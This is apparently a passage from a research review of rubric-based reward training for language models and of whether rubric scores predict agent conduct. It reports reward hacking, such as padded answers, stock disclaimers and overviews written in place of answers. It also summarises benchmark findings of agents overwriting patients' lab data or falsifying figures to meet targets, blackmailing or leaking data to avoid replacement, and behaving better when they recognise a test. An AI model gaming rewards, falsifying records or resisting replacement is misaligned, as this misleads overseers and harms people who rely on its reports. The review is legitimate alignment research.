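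A developer could instead use equal weights everywhere and ask people to check only the 2,222 verdicts that the middle rule wouldn't support. Those are 8.3% of all verdicts but include 54% of the contradictions. A statistical model trained to predict contradictions did about as well with the same amount of checking, so the rubric's rule is better only in that it needs no training and is easy to explain. Neither result shows whether the checkers would correct the errors.

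Some rubric authors may not know what weights they want. Pan and colleagues tried to infer each MultiPref rater's priorities from up to four earlier choices between responses with conflicting grades. With these priorities, the rubric produced verdicts in another 2.3% of cases, but 15.1% of those verdicts contradicted the rater. For two of the 80 raters, no set of weights fitted even those few choices. People may apply priorities that a weighted sum can't express, such as a veto. The owner of the sick cat might reject any response that recommends a human painkiller, however good the rest of it is. Pan and colleagues note that vetoes and strict orders of priority need separate rules.

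People may also disagree about how to settle a conflict between criteria. In 23 MultiPref conflicts, all four raters agreed on which response was better on each criterion, but in 7 of them they disagreed about which was better overall. In four of those 7, raters who gave identical grades, including how much better each response was, chose different responses as better overall. So a developer who leaves undecided cases to people also has to decide whose choice counts.

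## Does training on rubric scores make responses better?

A rubric that is good enough to compare finished models may still be a bad training reward. Two studies from 2025 found that training on rubric scores improved models. A study from May 2026 found that a model's rubric score can rise while judges without the rubric think its responses have got worse. How much these results conflict depends on how each study measured improvement. A second rubric may have the same faults as the first, so a gain is more convincing when it also appears on other kinds of measures, such as multiple-choice tests or the overall verdict of a judge without a rubric.

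### Rubrics against plain ratings

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. During training, the small model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and GPT-4o-mini scored them. The training algorithm then made responses more likely if they scored above the average for their prompt.

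In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The main baseline used the same judge and scale without a rubric. Using the rubric produced relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

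Only the GPQA-Diamond gain was measured without a rubric. That test is multiple choice, so extra facts and caveats earn nothing, but picking the right option is very different from giving advice that suits someone. The HealthBench gain is larger but less reliable, because GPT-4o-mini graded responses in both training and the test. The baseline model was also trained with this judge, but only the rubric-trained model was trained to meet criteria as GPT-4o-mini applies them.

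A second experiment helps to show where the gain came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 of HealthBench's own conversations and tested them on 1,000 others, varying what the judge could see:

| What the judge had in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
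| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as showing the judge the reference answer. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. So rubrics seem to help, but much of the total gain came from giving the judge a good answer to work from. The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', which helps developers who can't hire physicians.

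### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics directly with reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, four small models wrote responses of varying quality. A larger model listed the ways a response could fail and turned these into yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100.

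The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each instruction. A judge scored both responses on every question, and a program also checked those that code could settle, such as whether the response contains a keyword. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, then trained the model to favour the higher-scoring response in each pair. For comparison, they repeated the procedure but chose the better response in other ways, such as by using Skywork, a highly rated reward model.

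| Test | What it measures | Before training | Skywork | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | 77.3 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | Share of listed requirements met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | How often a response meets every constraint | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | Overall comparison with GPT-4 | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | Overall comparison with GPT-4 | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

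Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five tests. Three of the tests also check responses requirement by requirement, and the model gained 1.3 points on IFEval, 6.0 on InFoBench and 3.9 on FollowBench. The other two compare whole responses, and it gained 3.3 points on Arena-Hard and 2.7 on AlpacaEval. Correcting for length reduced the AlpacaEval gain to 0.9 points.

The study's title is therefore too strong. Checklists beat the reward model, Skywork, when the user had stated requirements. On general requests, where a judge compared whole responses, Skywork did slightly better on one test and much better on the other. Guiding a judge with OpenRubrics' rubrics produced a similar pattern, with a large gain on precise instructions and a loss on ordinary chat.

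Reward hacking also appeared in this study's initial experiments, where the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added one requirement, with the maximum weight of 100, to every checklist they used for the main results. To meet it, a response had to address the request directly, without off-topic information, and in a tone that matched the context. They don't report how much this requirement helped.

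### Credit that stronger judges reject

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, examines two ways training on rubric scores can fail. The judge may give credit that the rubric doesn't allow, or the rubric may reward the wrong things even when the judge applies it correctly.

To study the first problem, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of prompt type (medical or science) and training judge (weak or strong). The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded responses only for evaluation. On a sample of responses, the weak judge's grades matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and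 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge's matched on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit, and asked how many of them the whole panel rejected. For each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge gives credit now but didn't at the previous check, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel judges say the response doesn't meet the criterion. Both are 0 otherwise. The rejected share of new credit, over 300 test prompts in each domain, is

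$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

With the weak judge, the share of newly earned credit that no panel judge would have given rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are cautious, because credit that even one panel judge accepted didn't count toward the share.

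Part of the rise under the weak judge could happen without any gaming. A weak judge's grades are noisy, so some criteria will switch from unmet to met by chance between two checks, and these make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. But the medical model also got worse on other measures. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising and so did not show that training should have stopped. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the model climbed from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain.

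Starting with a larger model didn't avoid the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The training judges mistakenly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied a point without making it, or discussed the right topic without including what the criterion required. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

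### A better score and a worse response

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a strong enough judge solves the problem. They compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the same model before rubric training, using 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of responses once with the rubric and once without it.

The judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same models judged the same responses both times, so the reversal must come from what they were instructed to look for.

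The judges without a rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change when the two models answered HealthBench's prompts instead.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
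| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Each of the three judges rated the trained model lower overall, by 0.74 to 1.39 points. The science model trained with the strong judge came closer to an even result, but it still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric. Training with the weak judge led to larger drops in both domains.

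### What the rubrics paid for

The most likely explanation is the content of the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

With weights like these, a response could fail every absence-based criterion and make up the loss by meeting about a tenth more of the presence-based ones. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Nearly all of the improvement in the rubric score therefore came from including more things.

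The imbalance arises at least partly because it is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than every way an answer could mislead, wander or go on too long. HealthBench's criteria, written by physicians, are better balanced, though presence-based criteria still carry 76.1% of the weight.

Giving the existing absence-based criteria more weight might not be enough. On the figures above, the trained model lost only 2.0 points on those criteria and gained 14.9 on the other kind, so it would still outscore the untrained model unless absence-based criteria carried more than about 88% of the weight. The absence-based criteria were also poor at detecting the faults that training produced. The share of criteria for verifying correctness that were met rose from 36.2% to 39.1%, while judges without a rubric found that correctness fell. A model trained with different weights would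 learn to write differently, so this calculation can't predict what reweighting would do in training.

### How much the reversal proves

The "rubric-free" judges had no criteria for the particular prompt, but their instructions listed five qualities, including concision and relevance. Judges were to pay special attention to false claims and to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained model's responses had grown from an average of about 2,100 characters to 5,800, so the instructions somewhat favoured the untrained model. A patient who wanted a thorough answer might have chosen differently from the judges.

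The fall in correctness is also partly due to length, because the scale counted errors and gave the lowest score to responses with five or more false claims. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, responses that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the proportion of false claims barely changed with the number of criteria met. The model seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims overall. This is still a fault in medical advice, where a single wrong dose can do harm even if the rest of the response is correct.

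The study has other limits. All the judges are models. Medical and science experts checked the panel's grades on individual criteria, and the panel agreed with them about as well as experts usually agree with each other, but nobody checked its overall verdicts this way. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one training run for each combination of judge and domain, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The link between presence-based criteria and worse responses is a correlation, and they didn't train a model on a balanced rubric to see whether the decline went away.

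*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found this reversal in clinical consultation, though not in dialogue or writing. The reversal is therefore less likely to be the product of one unlucky training run, and more likely to depend on the kind of task.

### A HealthBench score that stayed up

The HealthBench scores, by contrast, seem to show improvement. Under the strong judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.319 at step 350, then stayed roughly flat and ended at 0.316. Physicians wrote these criteria, the model never trained on them, and the grader was neither the training judge nor a panel member. A developer who saw these scores would reasonably think that training had worked.

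Training improved the responses in one sense, since the model learned to include more of what physicians look for. But when the panel judged answers to HealthBench's prompts without a rubric, it rated their overall quality 0.24 points lower after training. Excluding ties, the untrained model won 57% of these comparisons by majority vote. An independent rubric can help show that a model has learned to exploit its training judge, as it did with the weak judge. It is much less useful for finding faults that both rubrics mostly leave out.

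The decline was milder on HealthBench than on the other prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. That can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because those judges never saw the criteria and the model had trained on different ones. Length is a more plausible reason, since the trained model's responses were 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the other prompts.

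The 2025 results are compatible with this. Multiple-choice questions can't reveal padding, and Gunjal and colleagues measured their other gain with HealthBench. The checklist study did find gains in overall comparisons, but every checklist included a heavily weighted requirement to stay on topic. Its model also learned from pairs of responses written before training began, so it had less opportunity to develop new ways of earning credit.

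### Stock caveats and tradeoff criteria

Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, improved more than any other category of criteria in the medical rubrics. The share of these criteria that responses met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Yet the judges without a rubric rated the trained model's responses slightly lower for safety. A response can meet these criteria with a stock sentence, whether or not the patient needs the advice.

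A criterion that only requires a response to mention a downside would probably have the same problem. A model could learn to end every answer with a line about downsides, much like the nurse's Response C, and a judge applying the criterion correctly would have to give it credit.

Requiring an explanation of how the cost affects the recommendation is safer, but it depends more on the judge. About one in six of the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues classified involved a response that made the main claim without the reason, contrast or qualification the criterion required. For a tradeoff criterion, the missing part would be the weighing of the cost. This is an inference from similar criteria, since none of these studies trained a model on tradeoff criteria specifically, but it suggests testing the training judge on responses that name a cost without weighing it.

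### Adding criteria for what to avoid

The little evidence on the obvious remedy, adding more absence-based criteria, is discouraging. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model with "pitfall" criteria and another without, and both scored 37.2% on HealthBench. They suggest that it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict the mistakes that matter.

However, this was a weak test. Their printed instructions for medical rubrics require each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A "Does not mention" pitfall penalises omissions, so it rewards inclusion like any other presence-based criterion. HealthBench's scoring is also mostly presence-based, so it could have missed an improvement in concision or relevance.

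### Separating excellent responses from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward mostly needs to be accurate about the best responses. In the standard theory, training with a penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the multiplier for a response with reward 1 is $e^5$, or about 148, times the multiplier for a response with reward 0.5.

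By their formula, if true quality is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, training on an accurate reward raises the model's average true quality from 0.5 to 0.90. The average after training is still 0.90 if the reward ranks the worse half of responses in reverse order, but only 0.60 if it reverses the better half.

To help the rubric distinguish between the best responses, the researchers collect responses from models stronger than the one in training and score them with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the top two and adds or refines criteria to tell them apart, and the process repeats. On medical prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against Qwen3-8B, an already well-trained model of the same size. Training with rubrics refined on four pairs of excellent and varied responses raised the win rate to 34.4% and the HealthBench score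 from 30.0% to 35.1%. In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2% to 49.6%.

The win rates are encouraging because they come from overall comparisons. But GPT-4.1 both made those comparisons and wrote the rubrics. This was a deliberate choice to isolate the effect of refinement, though it leaves open whether other judges would agree. The refined rubrics were still far from reliable at ranking the top responses. They picked the response GPT-4.1 preferred in 47.9% of close pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as wrong. With the refined rubrics, performance held up much longer in extended training but eventually declined.

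Refinement may also fail to correct the balance between criteria for what a response should include and criteria for what it should leave out. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, the new criterion is that the response mentions the patient's need for urgent imaging, which is one more thing to include. Only 6.6% of the refinements in health introduced penalties or prohibitions.

### Hiding criteria at random

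A fixed rubric gives the model the same target at every step, so a trick that raises the score once keeps raising it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Minglai Yang and colleagues remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria each time they calculate the reward. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. This requires no extra calls to the judge.

Researchers trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, grade them on other tests. The 8-billion-parameter medical model trained with the full rubric peaked at 31.2% on a hard subset of HealthBench around step 240, then declined while GPT-4o-mini's score for it kept rising. Between steps 400 and 600 it averaged 28.2%, while the model trained with half the criteria missing averaged 30.1%. On the science test, the averages were 50.4%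 with the full rubric and 57.4% with half the criteria missing.

In medicine, the peaks hardly differed, at 31.2% and 31.5%. In science, the model trained with the full rubric fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while the one trained with half the criteria removed fell 16.4. Dropout therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it, and a developer who could tell when to stop training would gain much less from dropout. For the smallest medical model, with 1.7 billion parameters, removing half the criteria made no difference to the late average.

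Removing criteria at random can work less well when some of them are similar. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which improved the results further.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded with rubrics, so these results can't show whether a judge without one would prefer the responses. Dropout also removes criteria at random, which leaves their average mix unchanged. If 90% of a rubric's weight rewards including things, about 90% of the remaining weight will too. Dropout is a reasonable defence against a model learning its judge's weaknesses, but there is little reason to expect it to fix an unbalanced rubric.

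### Making some criteria essential

A scoring rule can prevent extra mentions from compensating for a serious failure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mark some criteria as essential and set the reward to zero if a response fails any of them. They also use a program to check criteria wherever possible. If "justifies how it weighed the lost income" were essential in the nurse's rubric, Response C would score zero for failing it, however many facts it mentioned.

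They tested the method on questions about images, where it beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. The gain is real, but most of those questions have a definite answer, so it is weak evidence about advice. The rule also makes each grade on an essential criterion matter more. If the judge wrongly fails a good explanation, the response loses its entire reward, and if the judge wrongly passes a stock phrase, the rule gives no protection.

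### Stopping early and changing the criteria

A developer can also stop training before the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that point without paying for a panel of judges. They have the model write ten responses to each prompt while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those same responses with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods should move closer together as training succeeds. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it.

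Training also achieved little by the rubric's own standard. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when it could see the criteria. After training with the weak judge, the model never scored above 0.38 without seeing them. It could already meet most of the criteria, but had trouble inferring them from the prompt alone. Because the measure follows a rubric-based score, a developer can't use it to detect when the rubric itself is teaching the model to respond badly.

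The remaining proposal is to change the criteria during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that fixed rubrics miss bad habits that emerge only as the model changes. They list updated rubrics among the natural next steps but don't test them. The closest example in these studies is a requirement that Viswanathan and colleagues added by hand after their model began writing overviews.

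In principle, updating the rubric is a better remedy for missing absence-based criteria than the others are. An author who can't predict every fault can still write a criterion against one that has appeared. If a medical model starts ending every answer with the same disclaimer, the next version of the rubric can penalise disclaimers that don't apply to the patient. But someone has to notice the fault first. A judge without a rubric could do that by comparing new responses with older ones, but its biases, such as one against long answers, would then become part of the reward.

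## Do rubric scores predict how a model behaves elsewhere?

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on tradeoff criteria, and its score for advice on hard choices rises from 70 to 80. The developer may hope that the assistant will also score higher on other rubrics, that experts will prefer its advice, and that users will be better off following it. The developer may also hope that the assistant will behave better as an agent, using tools such as email or a command line to carry out a task by itself. Some of these four predictions could be true while others are false. For example, the assistant might explain to the nurse exactly what she would lose by resigning, but falsify a hospital's records when someone gives it a target to meet.

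### Other rubrics, experts and users

Rubric scores most easily predict scores on other rubrics. Training on model-written medical rubrics raised HealthBench scores, but both sets of criteria mostly rewarded responses for what they included, so they could share a fault.

Tests with less in common may not agree at all. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four safety tests covering harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and goals pursued by improper means. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. Identical rankings would score 1, and four random rankings would average 0.25. Twelve models are too few to rule out modest agreement, but a developer who picked the safest model on one test would have had little reason to expect it to do well on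 the others.

There is little evidence that experts would prefer the advice of the model with the higher total score. The physicians who checked HealthBench's judge graded single criteria and didn't compare whole responses. The test of *MoReBench*'s rubrics on philosophers' arguments didn't separate how well an argument weighs considerations from how fully it covers them.

There is even less evidence on whether rubric scores predict how users fare. The shopping study tracked users' outcomes but compared them with ratings rather than rubric scores. No study seems to have compared how people fared after receiving high-scoring and low-scoring advice.

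There is much more research on how models act, but no published study appears to have tested directly whether models that state downsides and tradeoffs well also act better as agents or under pressure. The closest studies compare what models say with what they choose, or train models on better reasoning and then test how they act.

### Value priorities and harmful requests

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, asked whether the values a model prioritises in dilemmas can predict risky behaviour on other tests. (Chiu also led the work on *MoReBench*.) Their dataset, AIRiskDilemmas, contains 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system learns that another has manipulated its test results, but shutting that system down would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and linked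 each action to some of 16 values, such as truthfulness or care. Each choice a model makes counts as a win for the chosen action's values over the other action's, and these wins give each value an Elo rating for that model.

They compared 28 models' ratings with published scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests, such as requests for help with cybercrime. Six values had statistically significant correlations with those scores:

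| Value the model prioritises | Correlation with resisting harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

These relationships are moderate at best. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranks. Testing 16 unrelated values would produce about one significant result by chance. Only the result for sustainability would remain significant under a strict correction for the number of tests. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they provide less evidence than 28 unrelated models would.

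Within the dilemmas, choosing an action linked to truthfulness was associated with a 78% lower risk of seeking power. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks, so part of the association may come from how it tends to label honest actions.

Even if the HarmBench correlations are real, they concern which value a model favours rather than how well it weighs values against each other. A model could always protect privacy without explaining what it sacrifices by doing so. Choosing between two written descriptions is also very different from acting with tools, although *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calls the share of risky choices on these dilemmas a "misalignment score".

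### What models say they value and what they choose

Chiu, Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more. Privacy ranked 14th of 16 values in both models' answers but first in their choices. The correlations between the two rankings were −0.12 and −0.32 for the two models. With so few values, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so the models' answers about their values did little to predict their choices.

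Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, found a closer match between models' stated values and their actions. They asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. GPT-4o mini had the highest average F1 score, about 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. Its stated value and chosen action conflicted in only 15.5% of cases. The F1 score may understate the match because it seems to give no credit when a model endorses a value and then acts on it, which is probably the most common case.

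Neither study asked models to write advice, but *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) did. It asked four models which of ten values they would encourage in a user's situation, then had them advise the user either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. A language model identified the values that the advice supported or opposed. The match between stated values and immediate advice scored 0.44 to 0.48, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. The reasoning steps lowered the match in three models and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash.

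Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning that the model appears to reason from its values but doesn't act on them. Some of the mismatches can be explained more charitably. If a model endorses achievement in general but leaves it out of its advice, this counts as a mismatch, even though a model can weigh a consideration and then leave it out.

### Choosing under pressure

The closest thing to a direct test is *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which compares a model's judgement of a situation with its choice when it is acting itself. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and must report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. A wait below 30 minutes would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The model OLMo 3 judged that Dana should report the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes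 in 20 of 32 attempts.

Each scenario has a matching version without the incentive, so comparing the two shows how much the incentive widens the gap between the model's judgments and its actions. In 19% of 136 scenarios selected using the model's own actions, OLMo 3 usually took the option it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of the matching versions. Part of the gap arose because the model reasoned before judging but not before acting. Across a wider set of 586 scenarios, where the model gave both its judgment and its action as single letters, the incentive added 1.8 percentage points to the gap for OLMo 3 and 2.8 for Meta's Llama 3.1. No such effect was found in three other models, one of which was run with reasoning switched off.

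One of the three was Tulu 3, which another developer had trained from the same starting weights as Meta's model. So whether a model acts on its own judgement can depend on its later training, even when models start with the same basic knowledge. The study doesn't identify which part of that training matters.

Reblitz-Richardson also had the two models with a gap reason about the stakes before choosing. In a control condition, the models restated the situation under the same length limit. Reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the wrong action more than the control did, by 7.7 points for OLMo 3 and 35 points for Llama 3.1. For OLMo 3, a single sentence naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect. These results suggest that reasoning about the stakes can improve a model's choice, and that the extra words alone don't explain the improvement.

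But the reasoning mostly made models more likely to follow the stated rule. In another 264 scenarios, following a written approval rule let an absent person suffer a loss. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect that person in 54% of cases when it answered immediately and in 25% after reasoning. That isn't necessarily worse, since people could hardly control an agent that ignored approval rules whenever it expected to do good. Still, a developer can't assume that a model will do less harm if it reasons more. All the models in the study were small, and they chose from a list of options rather than using tools.

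### Knowing better and doing it anyway

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested models with ODCV-Bench, which gives an agent real files and commands in 40 simulated workplaces where the honest result misses a target. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model decided without evidence that the lab results of the 25 who didn't qualify were data errors and overwrote them.

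Four judge models scored the severity of each run, and the researchers counted how often an agent deliberately broke an ethical, legal or safety constraint. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. When models later reviewed their own runs, they often judged them unethical. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that models that score well on tests of moral judgement can act destructively as agents.

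So good judgement in written answers doesn't guarantee good conduct. It could still help predict conduct if models with better judgement misbehave less often. ODCV-Bench can't show whether they do without a separate measure of how well each model weighs downsides.

### Training on reasons

Training experiments give more support for a link. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether agents would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime when tempted. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting the training examples with the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. When the examples also included thoughtful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

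The result most relevant to rubrics came from ordinary chats in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of agent scenarios, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. The quality of the advice mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

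Here, better written advice did lead to better actions. But the rewriting could have changed many things, including the recommendation and the tone, and nobody separately tested the effect of how well the responses weighed downsides. The developer was also reporting on its own models.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic project, studied whether models learn better from reasons or rules. It added a stage between a model's initial training on text and its later training on conversations, in which the model was trained on artificial documents discussing the standard it was meant to follow. In a small demonstration, two models received different documents but identical training on cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The model whose documents attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability went on to prefer cheaper art and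 transport. The model whose documents attributed them to pro-American values became more pro-American in its political opinions.

They then tested whether agents would leak company data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, adding the new stage to training on conversations cut the rate of such behaviour from 68% to 5%. Training on conversations that included reasoning, without the new stage, cut it only to 48%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7% with the new stage and to 14% without it. With much more conversation data, the two approaches performed about equally well on Qwen3-32B.

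To compare reasons with rules, they wrote three standards that shared five core rules. One stated the rules alone, another explained the reasons for each, and the third added many detailed subrules until it was as long as the one with explanations. Both longer standards led to better behaviour than the rules alone. The researchers also measured how often models twisted their own safety rules to justify harm:

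| Standard used in training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations therefore did more than subrules to prevent one kind of bad reasoning. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the amount of training text was the same. But detailed rules also helped, so the results don't support a general claim that only reasons work. The models also weren't trained on rubric scores. A developer who adds a criterion such as "explains why the lost income changes the recommendation" rewards the model for writing an explanation, which may not teach it the reason.

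### Capability, length and recognising a test

If a future study finds that models with higher rubric scores also act better, general capability could be responsible for both. Suppose rubric scores correlate with good conduct at 0.5, and each correlates with capability at 0.7. The correlation that remains once capability is held constant is

$$r = \frac{0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.7^2)(1 - 0.7^2)}} \approx 0.02$$

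so almost nothing would be left. Chiu, Wang and colleagues' correlations with HarmBench are simple ones that don't make this adjustment.

Existing results are mixed on how much capability matters. *MoReBench* scores correlated only weakly with tests of general ability. On ODCV-Bench, newer models misbehaved more than their predecessors in four product families and less in five, and the larger of OpenAI's two open models misbehaved more than the smaller (36.2% against 28.8%). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Capability is therefore unlikely to guarantee good conduct, but differences in capability could still distort a comparison between models.

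Response length is more likely to hide a relationship between rubric scores and behavior elsewhere than to create one. A longer response can earn more rubric points, but padding doesn't help an agent resist falsifying a record. The exception is a model that learns to reason for longer before it acts. The extra reasoning might improve its choices even if its training on tradeoffs taught it nothing about weighing them.

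Models may also behave well when they recognise a test. A written dilemma and an artificial office with an obvious temptation can both look like tests, so good results on both could reflect the same caution, which might disappear in ordinary work. Reblitz-Richardson checked this by telling OLMo 3 that the scenarios were part of a safety evaluation. This reduced the gap between judging and acting by about one percentage point when nothing was at stake, and had no detectable effect on the part of the gap caused by pressure. A larger model might be better at recognising a test without being told.

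A model can also do well on a test because it was trained on similar scenarios, yet still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test and almost never chose blackmail in it, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In another post, Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

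### A decisive experiment

Comparing models from different companies can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in too many ways. Researchers would need to train three versions of one model with the same prompts, judge and amount of training, changing only the tradeoff criteria. One version would earn points for naming a drawback, another for explaining how the drawback affects the recommendation, and the third would earn the same number of points for something unrelated, such as clear formatting. Researchers should also train each version several times, since two runs with the same setup can turn out differently.

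To keep response length equal across versions, researchers could reward only responses within a narrow range of lengths and then check that the averages match. All versions should also have the same limit on reasoning before acting. Before any other test, experts who don't know which version wrote which response should confirm that the second version weighs downsides better. If it doesn't, the experiment can't show whether weighing them better leads to better actions.

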